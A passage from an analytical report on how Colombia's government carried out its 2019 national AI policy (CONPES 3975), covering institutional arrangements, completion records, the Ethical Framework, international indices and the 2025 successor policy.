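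Under Duque, the follow-up committee belonged to a system led by a presidential office for competitiveness. Petro's decree of December 2022 abolished that office too, so five months after the Mission ended, both its secretariat and the office above its follow-up committee were gone. Decree 2212 of 2023 then reorganised the competitiveness system. *Misión de Expertos de Inteligencia Artificial*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, mentions a Technology Committee in the new system, with a general brief for productivity, competitiveness and innovation. Nothing in that brief ties the new committee to the Mission's recommendations.

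### The Mission and the planned council

CONPES had called for a different advisory body, an international council of experts that would advise the national government on AI. The Presidency was to set it up by October 2020 inside the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Medellín, which is affiliated with the World Economic Forum. According to Camacho Gutiérrez, the Presidency invited comments on a draft but published no dates for the consultation. Her 2022 report still lists the council as a draft, although the Mission had started work the previous October.

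The Mission did part of the council's job by bringing in outside experts to advise on AI, but it was otherwise a poor replacement. It started a year after the council's deadline, worked from the Presidency instead of the Centre, and concentrated on education, employment and its own three projects. It lasted nine months, while a council formed on time could have advised the government for the last 26 months of the plan. Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues present the Mission as a new initiative of 2021, not as the council that CONPES had ordered.

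### Leading AI policy from the president's office

The argument for putting the president's office in charge is that AI policy involves several ministries. Seventeen agencies led actions under CONPES 3975, and no ministry can instruct another, but the president can instruct them all. An adviser who reports to him can bring a dispute to his attention.

Yet the Presidency struggled to finish its own papers. Camacho Gutiérrez lists five AI papers for which it was responsible, and only two, the Ethical Framework and the task force paper, had been officially published. The other three, on sandboxes, the international council and data infrastructure, were still drafts. Because the Presidency was writing these papers itself, a shortage of staff is a more likely explanation than a lack of authority over ministries, though the pandemic may also have played a part. The office relied heavily on outside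 help. Guio Español wrote the task force paper and co-wrote both the Ethical Framework and the Mission's report, and development banks supported much of this work.

One argument against a presidential office is that it can disappear with the president who set it up. This one had two legal forms in just over three years and then had none, and none of the changes needed a vote in Congress. Work on AI continued under Petro, but ministries took more of the lead. The science ministry launched the AI roadmap and ran regional consultations, supported by DNP and the Presidency's digital transformation office, according to Minciencias' *Informe Diálogos Regionales Inteligencia Artificial*. The Presidency was one of three bodies that drafted the 2019 policy, and is named as one of eight in CONPES 4144 (CONPES, 2025).

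Ministries also change their priorities when a new government arrives, but they usually keep their staff, budgets and files. DNP's digital development directorate, for example, worked on the Mission's report under Duque and on the regional consultations under Petro. This is a reason to give routine work and follow-up to a permanent agency, and to use the president's office to settle disputes between ministries. One change of government is limited evidence, however, and a ministry in sole charge might have had trouble getting the others to cooperate. Colombia had not settled the matter by 2025. Universidad Externado's *Infografia CONPES 4144* (2025), a summary of the new policy, still calls for bodies with clear powers to promote, coordinate and support the ethical use of AI.

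## How much was carried out

There is no reliable figure for how many of the policy's 63 actions agencies completed or how much of its budget they spent. Searches did not find DNP's closing report, due in June 2023, or a set of half-yearly reports on the whole policy, though DNP may have written them. The best available record dates from mid-2022, when Duque's government was preparing to hand over to Petro's. It covers only two agencies and ends on 31 December 2021, a year before the plan was due to end.

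### The official record

*Informe sectorial del balance de cierre de gestión* (2022) is the closing report on the ICT sector by the Departamento Nacional de Planeación (DNP). It uses data from SisCONPES, the online system in which agencies report progress on CONPES documents. *Informe de empalme entre Gobiernos Nacionales* (2022) is the handover report by the Presidency (DAPRE).

| Agency | Actions listed under CONPES 3975 | On schedule | Behind |
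|---|---|---|---|
| MinTIC | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Presidency | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Together the two reports give the status of 14 actions, less than a quarter of the plan. MinTIC had 62.5% of its listed actions under this policy on schedule, compared with 75% of the ICT sector's 64 listed actions across 15 CONPES documents, though one action more or less would change MinTIC's figure a good deal.

MinTIC's list is the only part of the record that allows a comparison, and it shows the ministry keeping up with digital transformation but falling behind on AI. All three late actions belong to the AI objective: the data infrastructure, the standards for inclusive AI and the trial uses of AI in public services. The five on schedule all belong to the objectives on digital adoption and innovation. DNP gives no reasons for the three delays.

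In SisCONPES, "on schedule" describes an agency's reported progress against its target for the year, not against the end date in the 2019 policy. MinTIC's proposals for new legal texts were due in June 2021 but were still listed as on schedule six months later. They may have been finished by then, since the label also covers completed work, or MinTIC may have been working to a later target.

The Presidency's perfect score is harder to accept. It led six actions under the policy and reported on six, so the score almost certainly covers the international council of experts. That council was due in October 2020 and was still a draft in 2022, so either the indicator counted preparatory work or the target had changed. The presidential office for digital transformation also admitted delays under two other policies, on e-commerce and on economic recovery, and blamed the e-commerce delays on the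 pandemic.

Targets can change after a policy is adopted, as happened with a different policy, CONPES 3867. That policy, on preparing the state for the end of the armed conflict, required the Presidency to write a protocol for a post-conflict council, but the government came to rely on other bodies. After a review with DNP's CONPES team, the Presidency added a milestone worth 10% of the action, a chapter describing the bodies already in operation. The Presidency reported that 10% in late 2021 and the system approved it. A progress percentage can therefore rise because an agency has described what the government was already doing. Even so, adapting a task that no longer makes sense is reasonable, and the table still counts this one as late.

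The list also leaves out some successes, because SisCONPES drops an action once it meets its final target. MinTIC led 16 actions in the main text of the policy, but only eight were on the list at the end of 2021. The missing eight include the Ethical Framework, which the government had issued. If MinTIC had completed all eight, it would have finished or kept up with 13 of its 16 actions. That is the most favourable reading, since the Action and Monitoring Plan may have merged some of them or given them to another agency.

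Neither report shows what agencies spent on CONPES 3975. The ICT report covers the sector's whole budget, which pays for far more than this policy.

### Finished tasks and their effects

Even a full set of completion figures would show only that agencies had produced what the plan required. Most of the AI actions required a document, such as a guide, and were complete once it was published, even if no one read it.

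In two of the policy's digital actions, the government met its target for putting procedures online but fell far short of its target for use of the supporting services. MinTIC was to help move government procedures to a single state portal by December 2020. That year the government issued a resolution with rules for connecting agencies' websites and procedures to the portal, and by March 2022 it had digitised 43 procedures of high importance to the public, meeting its target in full. The related system of digital citizen services, which handles tasks such as online identification, had reached about 574,000 people, or 16.4% of its target of 3.5 million users. Both targets come from the National Development Plan, not from CONPES 3975, but they cover much the same work.

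The second action required MinTIC to work with universities, firms and civil society to carry out a plan for technological solutions to public problems such as corruption and insecurity. The action was on schedule at the end of 2021, and MinTIC's *Plan de Fomento Conpes 3975 de 2022* appears to be the result. It proposes training and a culture of innovation in public management. The document is good evidence that the ministry produced a plan, but judging whether the ministry carried it out, as the action required, would take information on which solutions agencies built and whether they worked.

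Where results improved, the policy may not have been the cause. Digital transactions in Colombia rose from 136 million in 2018 to more than 535 million in 2021. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación attributes the rise to government programmes, the advantages of e-commerce, and the pandemic, which forced people and businesses online. The pandemic began four months after the council approved CONPES 3975, so comparing transactions before and after the policy cannot separate its effect from the pandemic's.

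### The AI actions against their deadlines

| Action | Deadline | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity policy that covers AI | March 2020 | CONPES 3995, approved in July 2020 |
| Ethical Framework | November 2020 | Issued in 2021 |
| International council of experts | October 2020 | Still a draft in 2022 |
| Data infrastructure | December 2020 | Behind at the end of 2021; governance decree in 2022 |
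| Guidelines for data trusts and data commons | December 2020 | No longer on MinTIC's list at the end of 2021; completion unconfirmed |
| Standards for inclusive AI | December 2021 | Behind at the deadline |
| Trial uses of AI in public services | December 2022 | Behind a year before the deadline |
| Plan for AI sandboxes | December 2022 | On schedule a year before the deadline; outcome unconfirmed |
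| Funding line for AI research | June 2020 | Unconfirmed |
| Study of AI and the labour market | December 2020 | Unconfirmed |
| Report on regulation that affects the AI market | December 2020 | Unconfirmed |

An action marked "unconfirmed" may still have been carried out. The last three actions belonged to Colciencias, the Ministry of Labour and DNP, and neither handover report covers those agencies' work on the policy.

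The cybersecurity policy, CONPES 3995, was about four months late, a modest delay given its five-month deadline and the pandemic. It is a general policy on digital trust and security. Two of MinTIC's actions under it deal with new technologies, and both are training programmes. The one for public bodies covers tools of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the one for senior officials covers emerging technologies. General training may help against the AI-specific threats that CONPES had in mind in 2019, but it is not the same as protection against them.

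All ten of MinTIC's listed actions under the new policy, CONPES 3995, were on schedule at the end of 2021, but DAPRE's table seems to show no progress report for any of the Presidency's own six.

The data infrastructure took longer and was a year overdue at the end of 2021, although MinTIC was on schedule with its six listed actions under the 2018 big data policy, most of which concerned training and promotion. In 2021 the council's economic recovery policy, CONPES 4023, also required MinTIC to publish a national data infrastructure plan and put it into effect. The Presidency had to write a model for governing the infrastructure, setting out principles, roles and the data to be managed. It missed its 2021 target and finished the document in the first half of 2022 with help from outside consultants. Decree 1389 of 2022 then established the governance model.

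This is progress, though it came late and under a different policy. Counting actions can therefore mislead, since the same work could appear as a failure under CONPES 3975 and a success under CONPES 4023. In 2025, CONPES found that there was still a shortage of good, representative data for AI and that public bodies exchanged little data.

The government created a technical committee for sandboxes within the National Competitiveness and Innovation System. This gave regulators a place to coordinate, which was part of the Presidency's task. In its 2025 policy, CONPES listed rules for regulatory experimentation among the frameworks that explain Colombia's fairly good AI governance scores. But neither the committee's existence nor those scores show whether sandboxes supplied the evidence for regulation that their supporters expected. Judging that would require knowing which AI products went through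 a trial, what the regulators learned and whether any rule changed as a result.

MinTIC was behind on its AI trials in public services at the time of the last available report, but it had another year to catch up and may have done so. In 2025 CONPES still described public bodies' use of AI as low, though a handful of successful trials would not have been enough to change that.

### The Ethical Framework

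The Ethical Framework has the fullest history of the AI actions. It was due in November 2020. The government released a draft for discussion in August 2020, and CONPES dates the published version to March 2021, four months after the deadline. Any other publication date in 2021 would also have been late.

The consultation had a narrow base from the start because the 2019 policy had not named civil society as a partner in developing the principles. The presidential office was also poorly equipped to reach a wider public. In research for Fundación Karisma, Camacho Gutiérrez found that Muñoz announced the AI consultations from his own Twitter account, so people outside his professional circle could easily have missed them. Such a consultation can improve a text technically, but it is weak evidence that the groups most exposed to harm accepted the result.

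The published framework covered much of what CONPES had ordered. It includes recommendations for the public sector and mechanisms for putting the principles into practice within organisations. The mechanisms matter because a list of values alone gives an official little help in deciding whether to buy or use a system. Decree 1263 of 2022, on standards for digital transformation in public bodies, repeated some of this material. This moved part of the framework from voluntary guidance into a decree, which went further than the 2019 policy had asked.

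CONPES found in 2025 that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of the framework's mechanisms over the life of an AI system. Without them, neither the government nor citizens can tell how many agencies apply the framework or whether a given agency assessed a system before using it. CONPES also noted that the framework predates the rapid spread of generative AI.

The gap arose because CONPES asked in 2019 for ways to apply the principles but not for checks on whether anyone used them. The government could therefore deliver the action largely as written, a few months late, and still leave its practical value unknown. The standards for inclusive AI were to set requirements for each stage of a system's design, which might have made part of the framework more specific, but they were behind schedule when their deadline arrived.

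In its 2025 policy, the government in effect admitted that publishing the framework was not enough. One of the policy's action lines is meant to correct this by developing ways to verify and evaluate how the public and private sectors apply ethical principles.

### Judgements of the policy and of the country

The government has judged the policy favourably, but with little supporting evidence. CONPES 4144, the AI policy of February 2025, calls the 2019 policy a "significant advance" that ended in 2022. The passage mentions the 21 actions of the AI objective but not how many of them agencies completed. It mainly credits the policy with recognising AI as a driver of digital transformation and setting out to create the conditions for it. DNP, MinTIC and the Presidency helped to draft both documents, so this assessment is not independent, although the 2025 government had different politics from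 its predecessor and so had less reason to overpraise its work.

CONPES also made one direct criticism of the 2019 policy, that it did not specifically address how Colombia should govern AI. It cited a 2023 OECD study that had praised Colombia's formal coordinating bodies, including the committee on digital transformation that was to follow up the Expert Mission's advice. A decree later that year changed those bodies. An informal working group of the Presidency, DNP, two ministries and the foreign ministry also started in 2023, but no legal instrument defined its powers.

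The main finding of the 2025 diagnosis is that Colombia still has low capacity to research, develop, adopt and ethically use AI, which describes the country's condition rather than the policy's results. CONPES based its work partly on more than 15 technical meetings with 150 representatives of government, business, universities and civil society. Such meetings are a good way to learn what people think is lacking, but they cannot show what Colombia would have looked like without the 2019 policy.

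The diagnosis also relies on three international indices from 2023.

| Index | Colombia's rank | Score out of 100 | Stronger area | Weaker area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index (Tortoise) | 48th of 62 | 17.8 | Implementation, 46.3 | Research and innovation, 1.3 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | 53rd of 193 | 57.9 | Governance, 75.0 | Technology sector, 35.3 |
| Latin American AI Index (Cenia, Chile's national AI centre) | 5th of 12 | 53.2 | Governance, 73.2 | Research and adoption, 35.0 |

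The ranks look inconsistent mainly because the indices cover different groups of countries. Tortoise covers 62, while Oxford Insights covers almost every country in the world, including many with very little AI activity. The 2019 diagnosis used other indices, so none of the three can be compared with it to show whether Colombia's position improved or worsened during the policy.

The indices agree that Colombia scores well for governance and poorly for research and the technology sector. That fits a plan made up largely of guidelines, studies and strategies, though CONPES attributes the governance scores mainly to earlier laws in areas such as data protection. Using these scores to judge a policy is also somewhat circular. Tortoise, for example, counts government strategy among its categories, so publishing a national strategy can raise a country's score before anyone has acted on it.

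Uruguay came third in the Latin American index, two places above Colombia, with a score of only 35.2 for governance but 76.0 for research and adoption. Colombia's figures are almost the reverse. We can infer little about cause from two countries, and Uruguay is much smaller and richer, but good governance scores evidently do not guarantee that people and firms use the technology.

Academic work also leaves unclear how much of the policy was carried out. Thoene and colleagues, like Rivera Aldana, worked mainly from policy documents, so they judge what the government intended. Neither study was designed to check whether agencies finished their tasks.

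The successor policy, CONPES 4144, has 106 actions running to 2030 and an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos, nearly four times the estimate for CONPES 3975 before adjusting for inflation. The whole amount is for AI policy, whereas the earlier budget also covered the digital transformation of firms, schools and public bodies. Several of the new action lines cover subjects from the 2019 policy again, including investment in AI research, the exchange of public data and the effect of AI on jobs.
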